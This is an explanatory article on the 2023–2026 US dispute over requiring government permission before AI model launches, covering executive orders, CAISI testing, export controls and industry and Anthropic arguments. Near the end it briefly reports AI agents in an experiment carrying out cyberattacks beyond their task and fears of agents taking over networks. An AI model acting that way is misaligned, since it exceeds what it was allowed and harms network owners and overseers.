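# Industry warnings that government permission before launch would hurt AI developers and research recruitment

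## What government permission before launch means

Government permission before launch means that a developer may not release an artificial intelligence (AI) model until the government approves it. Some AI companies, investors and officials argue that the United States should not require this. They say that examining each model would take time, during which foreign rivals, especially Chinese ones, would catch up, and that researchers who want their work to reach the public would take jobs elsewhere. The dispute mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

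During 2025 Washington gave the industry little reason for the warning, because President Donald Trump had revoked his predecessor's AI order on returning to office and wanted light rules. Then in April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in widely used software, and gave access only to a small group of technology companies and banks. The Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. Weeks later Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared a planned review of AI models to the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines before sale. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes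 how badly the comparison fitted what followed. Federal restrictions also applied to the launches of two products in 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### From disclosure to a licence

People on every side of the dispute use "review" or "vetting" for arrangements that would burden developers very differently. A hypothetical developer finishes training a model on 1 March and plans to sell access to it from 1 April.

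Under a disclosure rule, the developer must give officials information but does not have to wait before launching. For example, it could send them the results of its own safety tests and launch on 1 April. President Joe Biden created a duty of this kind in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents authority over private industry for national defence. Companies whose systems exceeded a capability threshold had to share test results before public release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

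In voluntary testing, the developer gives government testers the model itself. They might spend a few weeks trying to make it write malicious code, then tell the developer what they found. The developer can fix the problem, disagree, or decline testing altogether, and it delays the launch only as long as it has agreed to.

When testing is required, the developer cannot decline it and may not launch until it is over, but the result does not decide whether the model may come out. If the testers need 30 days and begin on 1 March, the April date holds. If several other models are ahead in the queue, the launch slips to May or June even though nobody has found anything wrong, so the length of the delay depends heavily on how many testers the government employs. The European Union's AI Act imposes related obligations on developers of the most powerful models, covering safety testing and incident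 reporting. Voluntary and required testing are both forms of pre-launch evaluation, meaning government or outside testing that does not settle whether a model may come out.

A power to block or recall lets officials act on what they learn. The model still goes on sale on 1 April unless they step in, so the developer does not need their approval. They might forbid the launch on 28 March, or order the model's withdrawal on 20 April after a customer has misused it. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but recall hardly works for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because copies remain on other people's machines.

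Requiring a licence for every release reverses the default, so a developer may not launch if officials don't respond. It must file its evidence, answer questions, and wait for approval. How long this takes depends on how the law is designed. A licensing law can include published criteria and a deadline for the decision. It can also let officials decide separately for each model or customer at their own discretion, which is case-by-case approval. The developer then cannot tell its customers or investors when the product will arrive.

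Strictly, only the licence always requires permission before launch. A power to block becomes a permission requirement in practice when a developer does not dare launch until officials say they will not object. Voluntary testing can gradually become one too. Critics call a system "de facto licensing" when it is officially voluntary but developers feel unable to refuse.

Waiting for permission delays a model's release but does not necessarily delay development of the next one. If the launch moves from 1 April to 1 May, the public gets the finished model 30 days later, while the developer's researchers can spend those 30 days training the next model. The next model is delayed only if something else holds them up, such as the loss of revenue that was to pay for computing power, or a restriction on using the finished model inside the company. The warning about China depends mostly on delays to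 development, whereas most of the rules under discussion directly affect release.

### Who tests the models

The main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It can test and advise but cannot forbid a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first testing agreements in August 2024, and officials later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI joined on 5 May 2026.

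NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the work. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the model can do and not just what it ordinarily refuses to do. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some tests can take place in classified settings.

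It is doubtful that CAISI could run a compulsory system. The Associated Press reported in November, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), that it runs on $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the centre had to test models before launch, developers would probably face queues, and its licences would raise the question of whether the centre or the White House had made the decision.

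### Export controls as a launch gate

The Commerce Department can also restrict technologies without an AI law. Under the Export Administration Regulations, it decides which technologies companies need a licence to send abroad. It can write to one company and require a licence for a particular product without first publishing a general rule. An export-control directive is an order of this kind that restricts, on national security grounds, who may receive a technology.

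The deemed-export rule applies these controls inside the country. When an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a colleague who is a foreign national, the law treats that as an export to the colleague's home country. The rule covers researchers on work visas but exempts permanent residents and refugees.

Suppose that on 25 March the department tells the imagined developer that no foreign national may have access to its new model without a licence. This doesn't forbid the launch, but the developer has no practical way to check the citizenship of millions of users, so it cannot open the model to the public on 1 April. It also has to shut out some of its own researchers. It must wait until the department grants licences, narrows the directive or withdraws it, which is in effect case-by-case approval. This affects recruitment more directly than a licensing law would, because a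 deemed-export restriction can bar a foreign researcher from the work itself, while a slow licence delays a product.

The rule covers technology and source code. A customer who types questions into a model on the developer's servers arguably receives neither, so the rule may not legally apply to that use. But a company a week from launch may not want to test this in court.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

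Trump responded to Mythos with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it deals with the government's own computers. Trump told agencies to strengthen their networks, hire more security specialists, and set up a clearinghouse where the Treasury, other agencies and willing companies would find and fix software flaws together.

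In Section 3, which covers new models, Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' skill at cyber operations and to set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The definition does not include biological or chemical dangers.

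The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also work together to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so they can fix their systems before attackers have the same tool.

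The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, although press accounts usually placed them before public release. It sets no limit on how long the partners' stage may last. For the imagined developer, the government might have the model until 31 March and the partners through April or beyond, delaying release by more than 30 days. The delay could also be zero, because developers may approach the government about models still under development, and the official tests can then run alongside the company's own.

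Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models, so the order belongs with voluntary testing on the scale above. However, this exclusion governs only how officials may read section 3. They keep the powers they hold under other laws, including export controls. Developers also cannot go to court to enforce the 30 days because, under a standard clause at its end, the order creates no enforceable rights against the government.

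Trump had nearly signed a stricter version. The White House invited the heads of the leading companies to a ceremony on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying in. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the reversal to a call from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review would become de facto licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that day that the order "could've been a blocker" (Gold and Holmes, 2026, *White House postpones executive order on AI*).

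Accounts differ on who else persuaded Trump. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also called him at the last minute. Musk called this false, and Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump after the decision, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Politico also heard a more mundane explanation, that too few chief executives could attend.

The leaked draft, which appears in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, already contained the clause against licensing, in the same words. Its window was up to 90 days, but some companies wanted 14. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that 90 days would have been a real disadvantage for developers that took part, since they would ship later than those that did not. They also doubt that CAISI had enough staff, citing a recent three-month period in which six models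 came out. They still thought the security gain outweighed these drawbacks. Without the order, they argue, government access would continue through back channels on terms that officials set case by case.

Trump signed the order in private twelve days later. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, finds only two notable changes: the cut from 90 days to 30, and the addition of the Secretary of Commerce to the officials to consult. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, said Sacks had won the delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

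The companies were friendlier to the order in public. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought it "gets the balance right", and that Google and Anthropic each called it an important step. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, also welcomed it but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases.

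Developers may feel pressure to take part in the review even though it is voluntary. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute approved of the voluntary design but worried that the NSA director's discretion would let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it was in dispute with. He had Anthropic in mind. Earlier in the year the administration had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. That history makes pressure plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone used the June order to apply it.

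### The accord of 29 September 2026

The White House held a meeting in August on the framework that the June order called for, and the administration kept the resulting rulebook private. The companies made the next public commitment on 29 September, when Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his new official term for AI) with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Musk and Zuckerberg.

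Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee receive the reports. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that it also has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and Amodei told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord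 to 'self-police' AI development*. Developers do not have to show officials a model before launch, so they have less to do for the government under the accord than under the June order, though the outside audit goes further than disclosure alone.

### Chronology

- 16 May 2023: Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency license the most capable AI models.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110, with its duty to share safety test results.
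- 1 August 2024: The European Union's AI Act entered into force.
- 29 August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.
- 8 May 2025: Altman told another Senate committee that a requirement for government approval before release would be disastrous.
- July 2025: Trump released an AI Action Plan that called for removing onerous regulation, in the words of a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
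- December 2025: Trump signed an order against what he considered a costly patchwork of state AI laws.
- March 2026: Trump presented a national legislative framework for AI.
- April 2026: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and withheld it from general release.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 21 May 2026: Trump postponed the draft order with the 90-day window.
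- 2 June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, with a window of up to 30 days.
- Mid-2026: Federal restrictions affected the launches of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.
- 4 August 2026: The White House met leading AI companies about the rules for frontier models, which it did not publish, as Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and six technology executives signed the voluntary accord.
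- 8 November 2026: The Associated Press reported that the renamed CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing.
- December 2026: The United States still had no federal statute requiring a licence for each AI release.

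## The warning that permission would cost developers their lead and their researchers

The industry warns that waiting for government permission would reduce developers' revenue. A frontier model earns most in its first months, before a competitor releases something better, and a developer would lose those months to government review. Customers who couldn't get the model would buy from another company, and if every American developer were waiting for review, that company would be foreign. Investors would then see less revenue and less certainty, so they would put in less money, and the developer could afford fewer chips to train its next model. Researchers who want people to use what they have built would take jobs where that happens sooner.

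People in the industry worry about delays that sound short because a model may not lead its market for long. If a model leads for four months, a 30-day review that starts when the model is finished would use up a quarter of that time. The 90-day window in the draft that Trump declined to sign in May would use up three quarters, and a year-long review would end after two or three successors had appeared.

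The loss is smaller if all the leading developers wait equally long. If two American companies each wait 30 days, neither gains on the other, and each model still leads for four months, starting a month later. Only developers outside the permission system gain. If a foreign developer is four months behind, the American lead in products on sale falls to three months. It stays there as long as the delay remains 30 days, unless the wait also slows work on the next model. The claim that the United States would lose its entire lead therefore depends on the later steps in the argument, which involve revenue and investment. Supporters of the warning have offered some evidence for the early steps but have mostly asserted the later ones.

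### The Senate hearing of May 2025

Sam Altman gave the best-known version of the warning on 8 May 2025, when the Senate Commerce Committee questioned four technology executives at a hearing on the AI race with China. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow the European Union into a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) gives the whole exchange.

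Altman then explained why, but mostly discussed other laws. He said that AI systems need computing power, algorithms and data, and that American developers would fall behind if they faced stricter rules on training data than foreign developers did, or if the country could not build data centres and make chips. Only the end of his answer concerned approval. He said that if something prevents American companies from making the best products, people will use a better one from somebody else. He did not estimate how long approval would take or how many customers would leave.

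Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, agreed and answered the question more directly, saying that pre-approval requirements, including any that states imposed, "would really slow innovation". Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, said only that she agreed with Altman. Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, complained about a patchwork of overlapping rules, a separate issue from pre-approval.

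Nobody in the room defended the policy that Cruz had described and Altman had condemned. Brian Schatz, a Democrat, replied that he did not think anyone on his side was proposing European-style pre-approval. The EU's AI Act does not require a licence for each general-purpose model.

Smith had made a better argument earlier in the hearing, when discussing exports. He said the race would be won by the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. About 78% of people live outside the United States and China, and he thought Huawei's success with 5G phone networks had shown how hard it is to displace the first supplier to arrive. Su added that countries that find American technology hard to obtain will choose what is available. If they are right, even a short delay could do lasting damage, because customers who turned to a Chinese supplier during the wait would be hard to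 win back.

Phone networks may be a poor guide to AI models, though. An operator that has put one maker's equipment on thousands of masts will keep it for years, while a business that reaches a model over the internet can often switch with modest changes to its software. The industry's own account of how fast models age also suggests that customers switch. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, described "constant leapfrogging" between AI developers in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. If customers follow the best model every few months, a delayed developer loses revenue while it waits but can win customers back when it launches. The warning holds only if models age quickly and customers rarely switch. Both conditions may hold for some customers, such as a foreign ministry that builds its services around a Chinese model it has downloaded, but they are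 unlikely to hold across the whole market.

### Altman's changes of position

Two years before that hearing, on 16 May 2023, Altman had asked the Senate for a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier. He also wanted safety standards and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency, who would say whether a model met "stated safety thresholds". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, quotes his audit proposal in a collection of arguments for an FDA-style regulator.

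Licensing was a respectable idea within the AI industry in 2023. OpenAI employees helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published that year that described requiring a government licence to deploy frontier models widely as a more preventative way to make developers comply. The paper noted that air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking already require licences.

By May 2025 Altman wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, and that some policy was good. But he thought it could easily go too far, and he had become more afraid of this "as I've learned more about how the world works", though he did not say what he had learned. He also thought the country did not need technical standards from NIST, though they could be helpful. The other three witnesses said it did need them.

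In 2026 he partly returned to his earlier position. He praised the June executive order, and OpenAI published a policy blueprint that supported mandatory tests without a government veto.

Altman could be accused of opportunism, because each position suited OpenAI when he took it. In the spring of 2023 the company had the leading model, and licences would have burdened the companies trying to catch up. Two years later its competitors were close, and both the White House and the committee's chairman wanted fewer rules. In 2026 the realistic alternative to fixed tests was officials' discretion, which OpenAI liked even less. Altman may also have changed his mind, as he told Schatz, and many people did over those years. The warning could be correct whatever his motives. But within two years he both recommended licensing and called prior approval disastrous, so his authority should not count for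 much on either side.

### Slow reviews and political ones

*Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, which Daniel Castro wrote for the Center for Data Innovation in May 2026, was the fullest written case against approval. It came after Kevin Hassett had compared AI review to the FDA's work. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose donors include large technology companies. Castro called the fears about Mythos legitimate but thought approval was the wrong response.

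Part of the objection is that approval could take too long. Castro wrote that developers often measure a model's development in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. The comparison shows that approval can be extremely slow, but Castro did not estimate how long it would take for AI, and the White House was then discussing a window of 90 days. CAISI's small budget is better evidence that developers would have to queue.

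Sriram Krishnan, Trump's outgoing AI adviser, told the Financial Times on 3 July 2026 that there would be "sand in the gears" if developers needed lawyers to get each model past a central agency, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*. He promised that this would never happen under Trump. Before joining the White House, Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

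Krishnan explained his reasons at more length on 28 July, after leaving the government, in *Inside White House AI Policy*, an interview on the podcast Law, disrupted. He pointed to bureaucracy at the FDA and to nuclear power, where he said the United States had not approved a reactor for more than thirty years before this administration. That is wrong, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, and both now supply electricity. The Vogtle case still supports his argument a little, because the operator applied in 2008 and waited nearly four years for approval.

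In the same interview Krishnan defended the administration's decision to hold up models in June. He said Anthropic's new models could find and exploit weaknesses in almost any software, and the government felt caught by surprise. Officials wanted time to protect places with small security budgets, such as a water treatment plant in Indiana. Krishnan saw no contradiction with his opposition to approval, because the government could refuse to build a bureaucracy and still step in when a model threatened critical infrastructure. However, developers may find a sudden intervention harder to plan for than a licence with published criteria and a deadline.

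Castro's argument about politics has held up better than the one about aircraft. Castro wrote that technical decisions inevitably become political once a release needs permission, and argued that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic would have gone very differently if officials could easily have delayed all the company's commercial releases. Weeks later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. Fortune (2026) reported this as a continuation of the quarrel. That weekend Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, publicly congratulated himself on having thrown Anthropic out. Krishnan's account, in which officials were worried about power plants and banks, is also plausible, and officials may have had both motives.

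Either way, the government did this with export controls and didn't need an approval law. Castro is probably right that officials with a veto would be tempted to use it against companies they dislike, but that temptation remains even if Congress declines to pass a licensing statute. A statute that listed the permitted grounds for refusal might even have given Anthropic more arguments in court.

### The comparison with free speech

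Castro also objected to approval on principle. He argued that a drug is a physical substance that goes into someone's body, while an AI model is an information product, closer to software, publishing or speech. Americans have long rejected government approval of speech in advance, and the law instead punishes fraud, defamation and incitement afterwards. Even the narrow exception for former national security officials, who must submit their books for review before publication, has led to years of disputes over delays and cuts.

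This would be a strong objection if a model were mainly a way of saying things, but Castro cited no court ruling that it is, and officials were worried about Mythos because of what it could do. A customer can direct such a model to search a bank's software for a way in, while a book about burglary can only give instructions. Rules that targeted this ability would raise different questions from rules about which opinions a chatbot may express, although an official with power over the whole release could use that power for either purpose.

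David Sacks, the investor and former Trump adviser who had helped to stop the May draft, also preferred penalties after the fact. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Sacks wanted product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies. The two proposals are hard to reconcile. Product liability treats a model as a manufactured good, and American courts have generally declined to apply it to the ideas in books. Liability also works best when a company can pay for the harm, which is doubtful if the harm is an attack on a national banking system.

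Castro also argued that requiring approval would not keep dangerous abilities from anyone determined to have them, because foreign developers would go on publishing open-weight models that attackers could download. This argument is in tension with the warning about losing the lead. If foreign models can already do what the American one can, a delay protects nobody, but there is also little lead to lose. If they are several months behind, a month's delay gives banks and hospitals a month to repair their software before attackers have a similar tool. The security case for a delay is strongest when the American lead is large, which is also when developers are least likely to lose it by waiting.

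### Customers and investors after June 2026

The warning became less hypothetical on 26 June 2026, when OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but, at the government's request, opened them only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI had told the government who the partners were. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks.

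The point about defenders is the most awkward for the government, because security was its reason for intervening. A hospital security team outside the chosen partners has to protect its network without the best tool for finding flaws. OpenAI did not mention China, investment or recruitment in this passage, and it did not object to showing officials the model. It complied with the request because it expected that to be the surest way to get a general release within weeks. Meanwhile, it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

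OpenAI's announcement also gives better evidence than any of the speeches of how quickly competitors and newer models catch up. The mid-priced version of GPT-5.6 roughly matched its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at half the cost. The most capable version, Sol, was competitive with Mythos on ExploitBench, a test of skill at attacking software, while producing about a third as much text. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, less than three months earlier. A 90-day review of Mythos could have lasted longer than its lead on that test.

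Sacks responded to the restrictions in a post on X, quoted by Axios. He wrote that Trump had declared a year earlier that America was in a global AI race and that the way to win was to favour innovation, and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." He did not explain in the quoted passage how that danger would come about. Constantin reported that by September Sacks was telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that any lost time hands the race to China. Sacks seems to have objected less to a slower pace than to officials setting it.

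The evidence that customers would turn to Chinese developers was also mixed. Axios reported that use of Chinese open models had recently surged on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, and connected the surge with efforts to cut costs. The surge supports the warning in that some customers were evidently willing to switch, but an American developer that launched on time would still have had to compete on price.

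The claim about investment came mostly from investors. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios that the government's intervention was "hugely bearish" and would lower the value that markets put on AI companies, though he gave no figures. The reasoning is that a company's shares are worth what buyers expect it to earn, and those earnings look lower and less certain if officials can hold back its best product for an unknown time. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, went further and said that this was how to "crash the U.S. AI market".

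Other investors were unhappy mainly because they could not tell what the rules were. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". This objection applies much more to case-by-case approval than to a system with published tests and a fixed deadline, which investors could plan for as they do for a patent application or a building permit. However, Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, told Axios that developers may learn to pass clear tests without making their models any safer.

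### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic made its share prospectus public on 26 October 2026. A company that wants to sell shares in the United States must describe the risks it faces, and Anthropic's description took up more than 90 pages. According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, the company told investors that stricter AI rules in the United States and other Western countries might let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster and release products sooner.

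This is the first half of the industry's warning, and it comes from a company whose chief executive wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. The two positions are compatible, because someone can think a safety rule is worth having and still expect it to cost money. Securities law also gives a company good reason to mention that cost.

Anthropic was more specific about June's export restrictions. It had suspended all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and restored it after the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions. According to Zhou's summary of the filing, Anthropic warned that similar restrictions could return, last longer or cover more models. It also told investors that the deemed-export rule might apply to its technology and source code, and admitted that its compliance had not always been effective.

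Reuters, which saw the prospectus before its publication, reported a further risk, that government measures could damage the company's reputation among "existing and prospective customers, partners, employees, and investors" (*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, Business Standard, 2026). Reuters linked this risk to official actions generally, including the June restrictions. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) links the reputational harm to the Pentagon dispute, which could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. On either reading, Anthropic was describing the effects of government action against a particular company, and an approval system that treated every developer alike would not necessarily cause the same harm.

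Anthropic also wrote that a serious accident involving any developer's frontier model could provoke "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A developer that compares needing approval only with launching without it may therefore be making the wrong comparison, because an early review that prevented an accident might also prevent a much harsher law.

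The filing does not show how likely these dangers are. Companies list remote risks as well as probable ones, partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for failing to disclose them. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers thought a repeat of June was possible, but weak evidence that ordinary launch approval would make the company lose its lead.

### The claim about researchers

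Industry statements offer the least support for the claim that researchers would leave. Altman mentioned researchers at the 2025 hearing, but he was asking the government to let the most skilled ones immigrate to work at American companies. Su said the United States should be the best place to study and work in AI, and she wanted public and private investment to make it so. Smith's objection to pre-approval was about innovation, and neither Castro's essay nor OpenAI's complaint about the June process mentions recruitment. Anthropic's prospectus lists the possible loss of key staff, which Boston 25 News counted among the mundane risks.

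Krishnan came closest, in February 2026, at an event in New Delhi where he criticised the European Union for regulating too much. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had built a platform for personal AI assistants, was joining OpenAI in the United States, and Krishnan took this as a sign that talented people seek out places with fewer regulatory obstacles, according to the Swedish business site Realtid's *Vita husets AI-guru går hårt åt Europa*.

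One developer's move is weak evidence for that. OpenAI could also offer high pay, enormous computing power and hundreds of millions of users, any of which might attract someone from a country with no AI rules at all. Krishnan was talking about European regulation in general, not about permission to launch. If the United States required permission from all its leading developers, a researcher could not escape the wait by moving between them. They would have to go abroad or join a company whose models were too weak for the rule to cover.

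Krishnan could have made a better argument for the claim. AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in shares. If Kedrosky is right that uncertain launches lower the companies' value, their job offers are worth less too, even to a researcher who does not mind when the model comes out. The effect would depend on how much value the companies lost and whether employers elsewhere could offer more.

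## The case for letting government block a launch

Supporters of letting government block a launch mostly accept that waiting would cost developers money. But fines and lawsuits come only after harm has happened, and supporters think some harms are too large to deal with by then. If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, for example, a lawsuit can't undo the deaths, and no company could afford to compensate the survivors.

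Supporters also argue that a careful developer can't solve the problem alone. Suppose three companies each have a model that needs two more months of safety work. If one waits and the others launch, it loses customers, and the public still faces two unsafe models. Each might be willing to wait if the others did, but none can count on that, whereas a law would make all three wait.

The argument about irreversible harm is strongest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, and weaker for models that the developer can switch off. Delay can also do irreversible harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the most prominent supporter of a power to block, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a new model could speed up medical research, a long review might mean that other patients die before a cure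 arrives. The power to block is therefore easier to defend if it covers only the gravest dangers.

### Amodei's essay of June 2026

Amodei proposed a limit of this kind in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Until then he had mostly asked for transparency. Anthropic had supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He thought stricter rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, because nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear or how to test for them. Anthropic had found with its own voluntary safety rules that a list of requirements fixed in advance could miss some of the biggest risks, while requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance work. Because of Mythos, he came to think the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

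He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A developer that used more than a set amount of computing power on a model would have to submit it to a qualified outside tester. The tester would assess four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could do the testing itself, or authorise private organisations to do it and inspect their work. If the government concluded from the tests that the model posed unacceptable risks, it could block or reverse the release.

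Officials could use this power only against those four dangers. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but he did not say what form it should take. That is a serious omission, given his company's quarrel with the Pentagon that year.

It is also unclear whether a developer could launch if the tests ended and officials said nothing. In the same passage, Amodei asked for both the FAA's approach, under which the developer would have to wait for approval, and a power to block, under which it could launch unless officials stopped it. Anthropic's later draft bill is closer to a power to block, because officials could block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

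Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei himself worried about slow approval. He expected AI to produce more promising drugs than the FDA could handle, and he wanted the agency to accept quicker methods of testing. His greater fear was delay in medicine and missed risks in AI, which is reasonable while AI has almost no regulator. But an AI regulator modelled on these agencies might become as slow as they are, and he didn't explain how it would avoid this.

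### From launches to training

By September Amodei was more worried about what happens inside AI companies before a launch. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their own successors, and in an experiment involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their task. Amodei thought more powerful agents could take over computer networks and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months. He believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

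A veto over launches would do little about this kind of accident, because such an accident could happen before anyone asked permission to sell the model. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would also cover training and internal use.

Developers would first have to assess the risks of training a model, using it inside the company and releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outside firms would then test it, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Independent evaluators would also work inside each company, with access like that of employees, and judge whether its safety practices were adequate. Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* reports that Amodei suggested bank supervision as a guide for lawmakers.

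He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. He compared the wait to a control rod that keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. An agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on the plan. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day version, which exempts safety research.

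This wait is a development delay, the kind that the industry's warning about China mostly depends on. How much time a developer would lose depends on how much AI speeds up its research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. If that figure is right and the company lost all such help for 60 to 90 days, it would fall about 30 to 45 days behind. The real loss would be smaller, because its researchers could keep using the previous model.

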